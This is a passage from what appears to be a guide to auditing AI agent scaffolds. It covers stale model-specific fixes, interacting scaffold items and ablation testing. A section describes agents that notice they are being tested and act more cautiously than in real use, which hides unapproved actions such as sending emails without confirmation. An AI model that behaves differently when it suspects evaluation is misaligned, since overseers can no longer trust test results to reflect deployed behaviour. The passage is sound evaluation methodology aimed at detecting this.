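A scaffold often contains fixes for an older model's behavior. Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as its context filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". An unneeded fix may only waste resources, but it can also steer the new model in ways nobody intended. For example, an instruction to double-check every address could lead a more literal model to ask the user about addresses it already has.

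Results from one model don't reliably predict results from another. In Hasan and colleagues' study, the rewritten descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success on 3D design tasks by 5 points and lowered Qwen3-Coder's by the same amount. Wiedmann and colleagues found that for open models, the most important part of an agent's configuration was how much information it received, but that for Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit mattered more.

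A repeat audit for a new model can reuse the saved tasks and the list of inferred rules. The developer should test the new model with the old fixes in place and then with each one removed. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and has told its coding agents to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

### There are too many combinations to test

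A scaffold with 30 doubtful items has more than a billion possible combinations, and one item's effect can depend on another. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, more time raised the scores of agents with a large model but lowered the scores of agents with smaller ones. Their full test of five settings took 8,640 runs on only four tasks.

An audit doesn't need to test every combination of items, because the developer intends to release only one scaffold. The auditor can start with that scaffold and remove items from it, as Anthropic did with its prompt. This can reveal two items that work only together, since removing either one changes the result, but it can miss two items that have the same effect. If a description and a saved note both encourage the agent to email people about finished work, removing one may change nothing because the other remains.

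To deal with this, the developer can first remove all the doubtful items that concern the same action. If the rate of unconfirmed emails doesn't change, the developer has little reason to test the items separately, although two with opposite effects could still cancel out. If the rate does change, the developer can put the items back one at a time and test all four versions of any pair that seems to interact. This shortcut is a recommendation based on how interactions work, and none of the studies here measures how many problems it would miss.

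### The model may notice the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Comparing two versions of the scaffold helps to some extent, because both contain the same signs of a test. But if those signs make the agent ask permission every time, the rate of unapproved actions will be zero in both versions, and the comparison will miss a real effect.

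A positive control can reveal this problem. The developer adds a change that should make the agent send more emails without confirmation, such as the instruction "Send routine updates without asking", and checks that the rate rises. If it doesn't, a good result for the suspect description is very weak evidence. The control can still miss the problem, because an agent might follow an explicit instruction in a test while suppressing subtler habits.

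More realistic tasks should also help. With users' permission, the developer can take real conversations, remove personal details, and continue them from the point just before the agent decides whether to send an email. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used similar replays to study their security incidents. Replays can still contain signs of a simulation, so the developer should keep counting attempted emails after release and compare the rate with the rate in the tests. A large gap would be a reason to trust the tests less, although it could also mean that real users ask for different things.
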